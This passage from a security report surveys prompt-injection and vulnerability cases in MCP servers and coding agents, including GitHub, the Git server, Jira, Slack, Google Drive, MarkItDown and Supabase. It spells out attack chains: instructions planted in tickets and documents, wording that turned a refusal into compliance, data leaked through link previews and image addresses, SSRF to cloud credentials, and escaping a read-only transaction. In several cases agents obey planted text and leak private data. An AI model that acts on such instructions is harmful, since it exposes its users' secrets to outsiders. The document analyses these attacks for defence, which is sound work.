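The change of wording attracted the most attention. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the request alone but complied when the word "Additionally" came before it, apparently because the request then looked like part of a task already under way. Radosevich and Halloran similarly found in 2025 that small changes of wording reversed a refusal of file requests. But the evidence that this one word made the difference is thin. Levi mentions repeated tests with variations but gives no success rate for either version, and a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. The accounts also disagree about what failed. Levi and Expert Insights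 describe a change in the model's own response, while MCP Directory attributes the failure to a separate job that scans proposed output for threats. Noma's result does support David C's warning about attackers who keep rewording a request.

The missing defence was a rule about where private text may go. The writing stage limited what kind of action the agent could take and how often, but it did not check whether the text of an approved comment came from another repository. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains how such a rule would work. Every piece of data has a label for its source. An agent that may read a private repository has that repository's label too, and it may write only to places with the same label. A public issue page does not have that label, so the system would block the comment regardless of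 how the attacker worded the request.

GitHub had built only half of this system. Its integrity filter ranks content by author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it, and a team can set the lowest rank that the agent sees. The other half, which tracks private data, was recording labels but not enforcing them, and GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". If GitHub enforced the labels, an agent with access to private repositories could no longer reply to the public, even harmlessly, so a team would need one agent for public issues and another for private work.

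### A vulnerability or a bad configuration?

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and GitHub had not responded to questions from the news site The Register. Noma had suggested a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it at that point. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, and Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* state that GitHub later updated its documentation, but neither quotes the new text, so this is less certain. GitHub assigned no CVE number, according to MCP Directory.

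Several developers thought GitHub had nothing to fix. By default, the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The researchers had created a separate token with access to the private repository and given it to the agent, contrary to GitHub's advice to grant the minimum access needed. One commenter quoted by MCP Directory compared this to running an ordinary automated job, with access to secrets, on code submitted by strangers, where anyone would expect a leak and blame themselves for it.

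This objection is correct about the cause, and Expert Insights also describes the workflow as misconfigured. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the condition it demonstrates, and that the important question is how many organizations have the same setup. It suspects quite a few do, because one token for a whole organization is more convenient than many small ones, but it has no count. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the problem to a mismatch between what an agent has permission to reach and where its input comes from. Each can seem sensible to the person who sets it up, because broad read access gives the agent context and the agent is there to handle public issues.

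The dispute is partly about who should bear the consequences of a mistake that is easy to make. A product can make the dangerous combination harder to configure even if it cannot recognize an injection. When Agentic Workflows left preview in November 2026, it had read-only defaults and separate jobs for writing, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). These protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows that a team gives direct write permission, so the risk still depends on how each team configures its workflows. Read-only access also would not have stopped GitLost.

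### Three mistakes in the reference Git server

The Git server runs on the user's own computer and can work without contacting GitHub. Its tools show a project's history, compare versions, record changes and switch between branches (parallel versions of the project). In January 2026 the security company Cyata published three flaws in the reference version, `mcp-server-git`. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that an attacker could exploit them through any text the agent read, such as a README or a web page.

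CVE-2025-68145 was a missing check. A user who names a repository when starting the server would reasonably expect the tools to stay inside it. However, each tool call also contained a repository path, and the server used that path without comparing it to the user's choice. An agent could therefore work with any Git repository on the computer. The filesystem server in EscapeRoute did check its limit, but the check was flawed.

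CVE-2025-68143 concerned the tool that creates new repositories, which accepted any directory. This made the missing check far more serious, because private files could be exposed even if they weren't already in a repository. An agent could turn the folder containing the user's login keys into a repository and then use Git's own tools to read the files into the model's context. The attacker still needed another tool to get them out. Cyata also found that an agent could remove files from a folder by committing them on a new branch and then switching back to the old one, although a copy remained in Git's hidden data.

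CVE-2025-68144 was in the tool that compares versions. The tool takes the name of a version, but the server passed any value to Git without checking it. Git treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one option writes the comparison to a file of the caller's choice. The comparison is usually empty, so a hidden instruction could erase the contents of an important file. Unlike the branch trick, this leaves no copy of the contents.

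GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) classifies the flaw as argument injection and lists the tool for switching branches as affected too. The attacker could choose among Git's options but could not add a command. In a shell injection, by contrast, the attacker's input reaches a command shell, which can start a different program. Programmers usually prevent shell injection by giving a program its arguments directly, without a shell, but that would not have helped here because Git itself interpreted the argument as an option. The repaired server rejects values that begin with a hyphen and then uses Git to check that the value refers to an existing version. GitLab's entry gives the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.1, though published scores for the three Git flaws conflict.

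### How two servers together could run code

Cyata wanted to find out whether an attacker who could overwrite and delete files could also run a program. The Git server could not write a file with contents the attacker chose. The filesystem server could, but it had no tool for running anything. Many users had both servers, or used a code editor with its own tool for writing files.

Cyata's researchers first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain points, such as before it records a change. Hooks did not work because, on Linux and macOS, a script needs execute permission to run as a program, and neither the filesystem server nor the editors set that permission on the files they write.

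They then found filters, which Git uses to convert files automatically, for instance to standardize their format when a programmer prepares them for recording. The repository's configuration file specifies the conversion command, and a second file determines which files it applies to. Git runs the command through a shell, so no file needs the special mark.

An attacker can combine the two servers to run a command through a Git filter. The Git server creates a repository in a directory where the filesystem server is allowed to write. The filesystem server then writes a configuration that names the attacker's command as the filter, and adds a file that the filter applies to. When the agent uses the Git server to stage that file, Git runs the command with the user's privileges. A host that asked for approval would have shown the user a new repository, a few small text files and a routine Git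 operation.

A filesystem server can also lead to code execution by itself, as the shell start-up file showed. When combined with Git, however, the attack needed only a writable folder rather than a sensitive directory, and the code ran during the conversation rather than at the next login.

Cyata emphasizes that the flaws worked in any configuration, and Arghire repeats this in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*. This is true of reading and deleting files, which the Git server could do alone, but running code also required the user to have a tool that wrote files. Cyata considers that common and adds that some of the editors' routes have since become more restricted.

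### Six months to a fix

Cyata's first report reached Anthropic on 24 June 2025 and described the unchecked path and the tool that creates repositories. A day later it had the status "informative", which in vulnerability reporting programmes generally means that no fix is planned. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July describing the argument injection and the way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December. Users need version 2025.12.18 or later.

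The first report already described two of the three flaws. The second mostly added proof of what those flaws made possible, partly in combination with another server. A reviewer who assesses each server separately will tend to underrate such flaws, because the Git server alone only put private files into a conversation, and the filesystem server was doing what its users had asked.

The update does not change how Git uses filters. If a user gives both servers access to the same project, the agent can presumably still write to that project's Git configuration with one server and start the filter with the other. Cyata's advice to review which servers run together is therefore still sensible. Cyata also recommends watching for new Git repositories in folders that should not contain one, which would reveal the original attack but not this variant. A more direct precaution is to prevent the agent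 from writing to Git's hidden configuration folder.

### What raises or lowers the severity

For a server that connects to GitHub, the scope of the token matters most. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which cover only the repositories the user selects. A commenter on Hacker News observed in 2025 that the attack by Invariant Labs would have failed with a token for the one repository the user was working on. Claude might still have followed the malicious issue, but GitHub would have denied it access to a private README. The same limit would have stopped GitLost. GitHub enforces the limit outside the model and the host, so an attacker cannot get around it with better wording, and it does not depend on the user reading every prompt.

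Per-repository tokens are less convenient than broader ones, and Invariant Labs objected that traditional permissions are often too rigid for agents. The tokens also do not protect the selected repository, where an agent with write access could still change code or close genuine bug reports. A user who connects one server with a token for a public repository and another with a token for a private one has recreated the broad access that the tokens were meant to prevent.

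Public and private repositories should therefore be kept in separate sessions where possible. An agent that sees only public repositories has no private code to leak. If a session includes only private repositories, strangers cannot file issues in them, and the agent has no public page to publish on. Outside text can still get into private repositories, for example when an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an internal issue. GitHub's integrity filter ranks everything in a private repository as "approved", so it would treat the complaint like the employee's own words.

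Attacks are more severe in automated pipelines because nobody is there to decline a call, a stranger may be able to start the job, and an attacker can try again with different wording. These jobs also often hold credentials for changing or publishing software. GitHub notes that everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain by default, so an agent misled by an attacker can reach secrets that other steps of the job need. An attacker who stole such a secret could then act directly, without the agent.

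When an agent has write access, an attack can also harm people who have never connected an MCP server. LucidShark's *The Gemini CLI CVSS 10 Attack* describes how researchers at Pillar Security started from a single public issue and gained the ability to push code to the main branch of gemini-cli, Google's command-line agent. The flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, and Google released a patch on 24 April 2026. The article is a second-hand account, and it concerns an agent in a build pipeline more than an MCP server. But the entry point was the same as in both GitHub attacks, and write access made the outcome much worse. An attacker who controlled gemini-cli's main branch could have sent malicious code to everyone who installed the next version, whereas Noma's agent could publish a private file.

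## Collaboration and cloud storage servers: shared content as a way in

Companies use chat, ticket and document services partly to hear from people outside the company. A customer can open a support ticket, a guest can post in a shared Slack channel, and anyone who knows an employee's address can usually share a file with that employee's cloud drive. Text from outsiders appears in the same lists and search results as internal notes, so it is less obvious than on a public GitHub page that strangers can write there, and staff may treat all of it as internal.

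Before agents, permissions limited a customer to their own ticket, and the employee who answered it decided what to tell them. If the employee asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent can become a confused deputy, because it reads the customer's text while it has all of the employee's access.

### A support ticket that collects internal data

Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks and bugs, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal documents. Its Jira Service Management product adds a portal where customers submit requests. Atlassian released its own MCP server in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. The next month, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, described an attack on it from the customer's side. All three worked at Cato Networks, a network security company. The demonstration went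 as follows:

1. The attacker submitted a support ticket that contained instructions for an agent.
2. A support engineer processed the ticket with Claude Sonnet, which had access to Atlassian's server.
3. The model followed the instructions and fetched internal data that the engineer could see and the customer could not.
4. The model wrote this data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

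The attacker never contacted the MCP server and used only the engineer's permissions. The researchers also used a simple web search to find many companies' support portals that an attacker could target the same way. They did not report a success rate.

This attack leaked private text through a reply to a customer, which a support engineer is supposed to write, whereas the attack on GitHub's server used a pull request that nobody had asked for. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, a short post with the same title as the report, identifies this as another case of the lethal trifecta. He quotes Atlassian's description of the server as able to "summarize work, create issues or pages, and perform multi-step actions". The attack needed only these advertised features, because summarizing a ticket means reading an outsider's text, and creating or editing one provides a way to reply.

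Waizel and colleagues describe the risk as a pattern rather than one vendor's mistake, and they report no fix by Atlassian. They recommend a rule that blocks, or at least raises an alert for, remote tool calls that create, add or edit something. Cato sells a product that enforces such rules. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop the agent from answering tickets, which is one of the main reasons to connect it. Jira Service Management distinguishes replies to the customer from internal notes, so a narrower rule could let the agent write only internal notes. An employee would then have to copy the text into a reply and might notice what it contains.

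The report also describes a slower attack that the researchers did not carry out. An attacker takes over the email account of a partner company and submits a feature request. When a product manager uses an agent to answer it, instructions hidden in the request make the agent add a comment to every open Jira issue, linking to an imitation Confluence page. The next day, a tester clicks the link and malware infects their computer. This last step is less plausible than the others, since opening a page rarely installs anything on an up-to-date machine. The earlier steps need only write access, and colleagues would have little reason to distrust a comment posted from the product manager's account.

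### A ticket aimed at a developer's files

On 1 August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity published an attack that also began with a Jira ticket (Snyk, 2025). It targeted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the private data was in the developer's project rather than in Jira.

Willison explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* how an outsider could write the ticket. Companies often connect Jira to Zendesk, a customer support service, so that emails to the support address automatically become Jira tickets. The attacker therefore didn't need a Jira account or access to a portal. An administrator who checks only who has a Jira account would miss this route.

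The ticket looked like an error report, and the attacker had encoded instructions in a supposed error value. The decoded instructions told the agent to find a string that began with certain characters, as many access tokens do, and include it in a request to a website. The attacker identified the string by those characters and a harmless nickname, so the ticket didn't need to mention stealing, passwords or tokens, words that might have prompted a refusal.

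The useful limits were on the editor's side, where they could restrict which files the agent read and which websites it contacted. Making the Jira connection read-only would not have helped, because the data left through a web request by the editor's agent.

### How a link preview leaked private messages

The *Security Advisory* from Embrace The Red, a blog about attacks on AI systems, describes how the reference server for Slack gave an agent a way to send data outside the company, even when the agent could post only to one private channel.

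When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers request the page to show a preview, which is known as unfurling. If an agent puts a private message into the link's address and posts it, Slack's request delivers the message to whoever runs the website. Nobody has to click the link, and the attacker does not need access to the channel.

In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarize a document and post the summary for the team. The document contained an instruction to read the latest message in another channel and add it to a link. Claude posted the link in the private channel, and the attacker's web server received the message. In another demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a source file. The file contained instructions in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but readable by a model. The agent then took an API key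 from the project's settings file and posted it in a link.

A user who has restricted the server to a private channel could reasonably decide that posting there is safe and turn off the approval prompts. The channel restriction worked, but the data still leaked because Slack fetched the link in the agent's message, as it would for any other message.

The fix takes only two settings, sent to Slack with each message, which turn off previews for links and for media. The leak stopped when Embrace The Red added them to the server. A less strict alternative is to allow previews only for listed websites. But Anthropic archived the server on 29 May 2025, two days after receiving the report, and did not release a patch. It is unclear from the advisory whether the report caused the archiving. The package still had over 14,000 downloads a week, so many users were probably installing a version with a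 known leak and no prospect of an update.

Embrace The Red did not expect Anthropic to issue a CVE number, but the security company VulnCheck assigned one in July. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it in *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025). VulnCheck scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, whereas the blog estimated 7.5.

### Asana: customers' data mixed without an attack

Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that the server could show one customer's data to another. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana put the number of affected customers at about 1,000. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice, writes that Asana notified every customer with a user of the MCP server. The figure of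 about 1,000 may therefore count customers whose data could have leaked, rather than those whose data somebody saw.

Asana's server is remote and serves many customers, known in the industry as tenants, at once. It must connect each request to the right customer and limit every lookup to that customer's data. If one lookup lacks this check, a legitimate request can return another company's records. An editor at SANS (2025), a security training institute, attributes the incident, which was not prompt injection, to incomplete enforcement of access control. But Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, notes that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error.

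Defences against planted instructions do not help here, because there is no hostile text to detect, the user really wants the call shown in the approval prompt, and the model behaves correctly. Permissions did limit the damage, since the exposed data stayed within what an MCP user was allowed to open, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. A customer that had connected only accounts with narrow access would have had less data at risk.

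An agent can also make this kind of leak harder to notice. Someone who opens another company's project directly will probably notice the unfamiliar name, but if an agent summarizes fifty overdue tasks, a few from another company may go unnoticed. SANS therefore advised administrators to check AI-generated answers as well as access logs. Asana asked customers to delete any data that did not belong to them, which meant first finding it in saved conversations.

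Asana reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug. It fixed the code and kept the server offline until 17 June, then reset every connection so that customers had to reconnect deliberately. A copy of Asana's status page in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) describes the outage as "maintenance" on 5 June and does not mention a bug until 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. Until then, customers had no reason to look for other companies' data in their own records.

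Asana now offers a second version of the server. Users must authorize each connection with their Asana account, and administrators can block particular client programs. These controls determine who can connect, but customers still depend on Asana to keep each customer's data separate.

### A community Atlassian server open to the local network

A server that runs on the user's computer and holds only that user's token cannot mix up customers in this way, but it can expose the computer. In February 2026, Pluto Security, a company that studies MCP servers, published two such flaws in mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Jira and Confluence and had over four million downloads. mcp-atlassian is independent of the official Atlassian server that Cato attacked.

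A host can run mcp-atlassian as a private process on the same machine, or a user can start it as a network service, for example to share it with a team. In network mode, it accepted connections from other machines by default and required no authentication, so anyone on the same office or café network could call its tools directly, without going through a language model.

CVE-2026-27825 was in the tool that downloads Confluence attachments. The caller chose where to save the file, and the server would write it anywhere its privileges allowed. NVD's *CVE-2026-27825 Detail* notes that the attacker controls both the destination and, through the attachment, the contents. For example, a file saved among the machine's scheduled tasks would soon run as a program.

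CVE-2026-27826 was a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw. Callers could set the address of the Jira or Confluence site in a custom HTTP header, and the MCP server did not check it. An attacker could therefore direct the server to a fake Atlassian site. The attacker supplied their own token, so the flaw did not expose the victim's Atlassian credentials.

Together, the flaws let an attacker take over the machine. The server connected to the imitation site, downloaded a malicious attachment and saved it where the computer would later run it. The attacker could also steal files, because the upload tools accepted the path of any file and sent it to the site in use. The tool was documented as able to upload files from any location, so this theft did not depend on a faulty path check.

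OSV's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026) mentions that an attacker who controls the site also controls the text that the server returns to an agent, and can insert instructions into what look like genuine Jira results. Someone outside the network could instead try to use a ticket to persuade an agent to download an attachment to a dangerous location. Pluto Security considers this less reliable because the model has to follow the ticket's instructions.

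The maintainer released a fix, version 0.17.0, on 24 February, two weeks after Pluto first made contact and five days after Pluto sent its full reports. The new version resolves symbolic links before checking the destination of a download. It also looks up where a web address leads, rejects internal addresses and repeats the check when a site redirects the server. Administrators can also restrict the server to a list of permitted domains. The security company Arctic Wolf gives the same release date in its own bulletin.

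By default, the new path check allows any location within the directory where the server was started, so starting it in a home directory would still leave the shell's start-up file exposed. Pluto Security says the check covers downloads but does not mention uploads. Users who update should still keep the server off the network or require authentication, and run it in a container without valuable files. Pluto had seen no attacks when it published, but an outdated copy of the server on Docker Hub, a site for ready-made containers, was still vulnerable.

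### Poisoned documents in a shared drive

An attacker can often deliver a document directly to a victim's cloud storage account. Services such as Google Drive let people share files with strangers, and a shared file can then appear in the recipient's searches. An agent looking for documents about a contract may retrieve the attacker's file along with the company's own. This is retrieval-agent deception, as in the 2025 audit of the filesystem server, except that the victim does not have to download the document and add it to a collection.

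In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity gave the best-known demonstration, using ChatGPT's built-in Google Drive connector rather than an MCP server. They shared a document that contained instructions in tiny white letters. When the victim asked ChatGPT for a summary, it followed the instructions, searched the drive for API keys and put them in the address of an image. ChatGPT then requested the image to display it, which sent the keys to the attacker. OpenAI had a check for unsafe image addresses, but the researchers used addresses on Microsoft's cloud storage, which the check accepted. OpenAI then blocked this technique.

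The connector could only read, so the data had to leave through another part of the product. The same applies to the reference MCP server for Google Drive. OpenAI could block that route because it controlled both the connector and the program that displayed the image. With MCP, the developer of a Drive server does not control how the host displays images or whether the user has also connected a Slack server that allows link previews.

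A storage server with write access gives attackers a simpler way to extract data. An attacker could share a document that the victim is allowed to edit and use hidden instructions to direct the agent to add its findings there. The attacker owns the document, so they can read the additions. Filters for suspicious images and links would not detect this, because the agent only edits a file in the user's drive. The method is similar to having an agent write internal data into the customer's ticket.

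Attackers can also use documents to damage files rather than steal them. In the programme for DefCamp 2025, a security conference, Cato Networks announced a demonstration in which a simple text file led a legitimate MCP server to encrypt the victim's files silently. On a shared drive, the encrypted versions could also replace colleagues' copies. Storage services usually keep earlier versions of a file, so the files may be recoverable if the agent cannot delete those versions too.

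As with filesystem servers, no update removes this risk. Operators can reduce it by limiting which documents the agent can find and where it can write. A server restricted to one folder where only employees can add files would not return a stranger's document. Hidden text is also a reason to show users what the model received, since a person who opened Zenity's document would have seen an ordinary page.

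### From a document converter to cloud credentials

Agents often use a converter to turn PDFs, office documents and web pages into plain text. One such converter is Microsoft's MarkItDown, whose MCP server has a tool that takes a document's address and returns the text. In January 2026, researchers at the security company BlueRock reported that the tool would fetch any address. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, this included internal web addresses and local files.

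The most serious consequence arises on rented cloud machines. An Amazon Web Services customer can assign a machine a role, which is a set of permissions for the software running there, such as permission to read files from the company's cloud storage. A program gets temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service, at a fixed address that only the machine can reach. This means developers don't have to store permanent keys on the machine.

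IMDSv1, the older version of the service, returns the credentials in response to an ordinary web request. Its design assumes that any request from the machine comes from software entitled to them. SSRF violates this assumption because the MarkItDown server runs on the machine but may be fetching an address for someone else. An attacker supplies the metadata service's address in place of a document's, and the tool returns the credentials as text. BlueRock obtained an access key, a secret key and a session token this way, according to the website OpenClawAI.

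The attacker can then use the credentials from another computer until they expire. The security company Bishop Fox notes that the consequences depend on the role's privileges. The full takeover of the cloud account that Petri warns of would require a role with very broad permissions, while a role that can only read one folder would limit the attacker to reading that folder.

If the server accepts calls from the network, an attacker can call the tool directly and receive the credentials. If the attacker instead plants the address in a document that an agent reads, the credentials enter the agent's conversation, and the attacker still needs a way to get them out.

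### Is unrestricted fetching a flaw?

Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that the scenario posed no significant risk to customers. The statement, which Petri quotes, said a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it wasn't designed for. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports that Microsoft also rejected a separate finding, about MarkItDown, as working as intended.

Microsoft has a point about the tool's purpose. A converter has to fetch documents, and a user on a laptop may well want to convert a local file or a page on the company's internal site. A laptop also has no metadata service to attack. The word "deliberately" is the weaker part of the reply, because with an MCP server the model supplies the address and may have taken it from a stranger's document. The user may have asked only for a summary.

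Other developers have treated similar behaviour as a vulnerability. GCVE (2025) lists a CVE, fixed in version 1.0.0, for mcp-markdownify-server, another converter whose web tools could fetch addresses chosen by an attacker. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026), a May advisory, describes the same route to cloud credentials in auth-fetch-mcp, including on machines hosted by Google and Microsoft. That server could also save what it fetched to disk.

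BlueRock examined more than 7,000 MCP servers and classified 36.7% as potentially vulnerable to SSRF, according to OpenClawAI. Bishop Fox gives the number as 2,500, which is consistent with that share. A server's code can show that it fetches addresses without restriction, so the count supports the conclusion that missing address checks are common. But a third of MCP servers would not necessarily expose cloud credentials, because that also depends on whether users run the server on a cloud machine with a role and whether an attacker can influence the address, which the code can't show.

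Owners of cloud machines can protect the credentials without waiting for each server's developer. Amazon's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, requires a program to obtain a session token with a PUT request and then include the token in a header when it asks for the credentials. MarkItDown's tool lets the caller choose an address but not the request type or headers, so it cannot complete either step. This protection works only if the owner requires IMDSv2, because a machine that also accepts the older version remains vulnerable. Petri reports that most Amazon machines still rely on the older version, but gives no figure.

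| Where the converter runs | What unrestricted fetching can reach |
|---|---|
| A laptop | Local files and pages on the home or office network |
| A cloud machine without a role | Files on the machine and internal services, but no role credentials |
| A cloud machine with a role that accepts IMDSv1 | The same, plus the role's credentials |
| A cloud machine with a role that requires IMDSv2 | Files and internal services, but not the role's credentials by simple fetching |

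IMDSv2 protects only the metadata service. An attacker who can make the converter read local files may find other passwords there, and internal websites may reveal information to any machine on the network. A complete fix has to be made in the converter or the network's firewall. The developer can add an address check like the one mcp-atlassian added, but the server should then connect to the exact address it approved, because a domain name can resolve to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later.

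### External sharing, tenant separation and cloud roles

For ticket, chat and storage servers, the severity of a planted instruction depends first on who can write the content the agent reads. A Jira project used only by employees is much safer than one connected to a customer portal. External sharing settings do not always show whether outsiders can add content, as in the case of the automatic link from support email to Jira. Administrators also need to check which other systems create tickets, messages and files.

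Many companies cannot close these channels because their business depends on hearing from customers. They can instead give the agent that handles customer tickets a separate account that can access only those tickets and some public help pages. An instruction in a ticket could still produce a bad reply, but the agent would have no internal documents to disclose. The agent could still see one customer's tickets while answering another, so the strictest version limits each session to one customer. This follows the rule on privileges that David C cites.

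When a provider fails to keep customers' data separate, a customer's sharing settings make little difference. The severity depends on how many customers use the server, how long the fault lasts and what their connected accounts can open. An administrator's account could expose most of a company's projects, so a customer can limit the exposure by connecting an account with access to only one. A customer can also wait before connecting a newly launched server to sensitive work, since Asana's fault appears to have been present from launch and the company took almost five weeks to find it.

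A machine's cloud role can matter more than the flaw in a converter or any other server that fetches addresses. A program that only turns documents into text rarely needs permission to use other cloud services. If the machine has no role, the metadata service has no role credentials to return, whichever version it runs and whether or not the developer agrees that the converter needs a fix.

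## Database servers: planted instructions and faulty query checks

Customers add text to a company's database whenever they fill in a form, without anyone first sharing a file with them or inviting them to a channel. The same database may hold passwords or payment records in another table. An agent that can query it can read both hostile text and private data with a single tool.

Most database servers offer a tool that accepts SQL commands. `SELECT` reads rows, while others, such as `INSERT` and `DELETE`, change them. Because the model writes the whole command, a developer who wants the agent only to read has to block all other commands, and many of these restrictions have failed.

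### A support ticket that returned secret tokens

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for people who build apps, and its MCP server lets an agent manage them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, described in July how General Analysis, an AI security company, had attacked an agent that used this server. The researchers imagined a company with a customer-support system. According to Tansive, an open-source project with a defence against the attack, the system kept tickets in one table, `support_tickets`, and the messages about them in another, `support_messages`. The database also contained a sensitive table, `integration_tokens`, with keys that no customer should see. The attack went as follows:

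1. The attacker opened a ticket as an ordinary customer. Part of the message addressed the agent in the code editor Cursor and told it to read the table of tokens and add the contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent queried the database through Supabase's server and read the attacker's message.
4. The agent ran one query to read the tokens and another to insert them into the ticket as a new message.
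5. The attacker reloaded the ticket page and saw the tokens.

The attack on Atlassian's server also used a ticket both to deliver the instructions and to return the stolen data. In the Supabase attack, the ticket and the secrets were in the same database, so a single server supplied the whole lethal trifecta, as Willison points out. The attacker's message named the table of tokens, but a real attacker might not need to know the name, because Supabase's server has a tool that lists the tables.

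### Why row-level security did not help

A program connects to PostgreSQL under a role, which is an account with its own permissions. Ordinary permissions cover whole tables. Row-level security adds a condition on individual rows, for example that customers can see only the messages in their own tickets. The database applies this condition to every query the role makes, so a customer cannot see someone else's messages even if the app's programmer forgets to filter them out.

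Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three roles in the demonstration. Customers had a role that could only create their own tickets and messages. Support staff had one that could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected as `service_role`, which Supabase exempts from row-level security by design.

The attacker's text therefore passed from the least privileged role to the most privileged one without breaking any database rule. If a support staff member had used an agent under their own role, the same message could not have exposed the tokens.

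Supabase later disputed the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It said row-level security was fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server had operated "at a higher privilege" in this case. Both statements are accurate, because the database enforced its rules but those rules did not restrict `service_role`. Row-level security therefore would not have protected the tokens, even if a developer had relied on it to do so.

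### How Supabase responded

Supabase had added three mitigations a few weeks before one of its engineers answered the criticism. Its documentation encouraged users to choose read-only access by default. The server wrapped query results in text that discouraged the model from following commands inside the data. Supabase wrote tests to check that the attack did not work on less capable models.

The engineer reported that the published attacks no longer worked, and that even a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was now much less likely to follow planted instructions. But the engineer called Supabase's changes mitigations and described prompt injection as generally unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's disclosure process nor answered its messages. If so, Supabase lost a chance to test its changes against the researchers' own variations of the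 attack, though that doesn't affect whether the original attack worked.

Wrapping the results still leaves the model to decide whether to follow instructions in them, and an attacker can write a ticket that imitates the end of the wrapper or gives a plausible reason to ignore it. Tests with known attacks are mainly useful for catching changes that make the server worse.

By September, the company had become more cautious. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledges that the warnings, along with experiments in detecting dangerous content, "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live data of an app's real users), but to use a test database or anonymized records instead. Supabase also said it knew of no customer who had suffered a data leak through MCP.

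The article's author at first wanted to dispute the researchers' setup, but then recognized that many people who build apps by prompting a model have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. The advice is sound, but these users are probably the least likely to follow it.

Supabase also recommends approving each tool call manually, but warns of confirmation fatigue and of long requests that hide text off screen. Users who depend on the model to write all their SQL may also be unable to judge the query.

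Supabase suggests a design called CaMeL for companies that run the whole system, including the model. One model plans the work from the user's request, and a second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted text. A ticket could then affect the wording of a summary, but it could not add a query to the plan. Cursor's users cannot easily adopt this because the editor gives one agent both the ticket and the ability to run SQL.

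### The limits of read-only mode

In Supabase's read-only mode, the server runs the agent's SQL as a PostgreSQL user without write permission, so the database refuses changes even if the model attempts them. The mode also disables other tools that modify a project, including one that publishes small programs on Supabase's servers. If that tool remained available, an injected instruction could make the agent publish a program that sends records out without changing them.

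Users have to turn this protection on themselves. In July 2026, Supabase's README for the server recommended read-only mode by default, but its sample configuration contained only the server's address, without the setting. A user who copied it would get write access to every project in their account. Addresses copied from Supabase's dashboard or documentation included the safer settings.

Willison says read-only mode removes one part of the trifecta, because the agent can no longer send data to the attacker by writing to the database. He considers the remaining risk enormous. In the General Analysis attack, the agent could still read the tokens into the conversation if the read-only user had access to that table. Only the developer would see them if nothing in the session could send them further.

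Even with a read-only database, the tokens could leak through another tool that can send data out. The attacker's message could tell the agent to email the tokens or include them in a web request, as happened in the attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket. Developers therefore still need to check every other tool in the session.

The database can sometimes provide this channel too. PostgreSQL's optional dblink functions connect to another database over the network, and a `SELECT` command can call them. If the configuration permits the connection, a query can send data out without changing any local records. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, a guide to a vulnerability in a PostgreSQL server from AWS Labs, reports that the June 2026 update blocks these functions.

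### A read-only transaction that the agent could end

The reference PostgreSQL server promised read-only access, but one tool call could delete every table. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) traces the problem to how the server used transactions, which group database commands so that they take effect together or not at all. For each tool call, the server did three things:

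1. It opened a read-only transaction. PostgreSQL refuses any change inside one.
2. It ran the agent's SQL.
3. It rolled the transaction back, which ended it and undid anything left inside it.

The library that connected the server to PostgreSQL accepted several commands separated by semicolons in one query. The agent's SQL could therefore begin with `COMMIT`, which ended the read-only transaction. Any commands after it ran with all the permissions of the database account, and the server's later rollback could not undo them because the transaction had already ended.

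This was SQL injection even though the tool existed to run whatever SQL the agent supplied. The server inserted that SQL into a sequence of its own commands, and the SQL could change what the sequence did. The attacker could be a chatbot user who presented the harmful text as part of a database migration, or the same request could appear in a document or ticket.

Datadog's fix sends the agent's SQL as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one command. Prepared statements usually keep input separate from the command, but that is impossible here because the agent's whole input is a command. The one-command limit still stops the agent from ending the transaction and then running another command.

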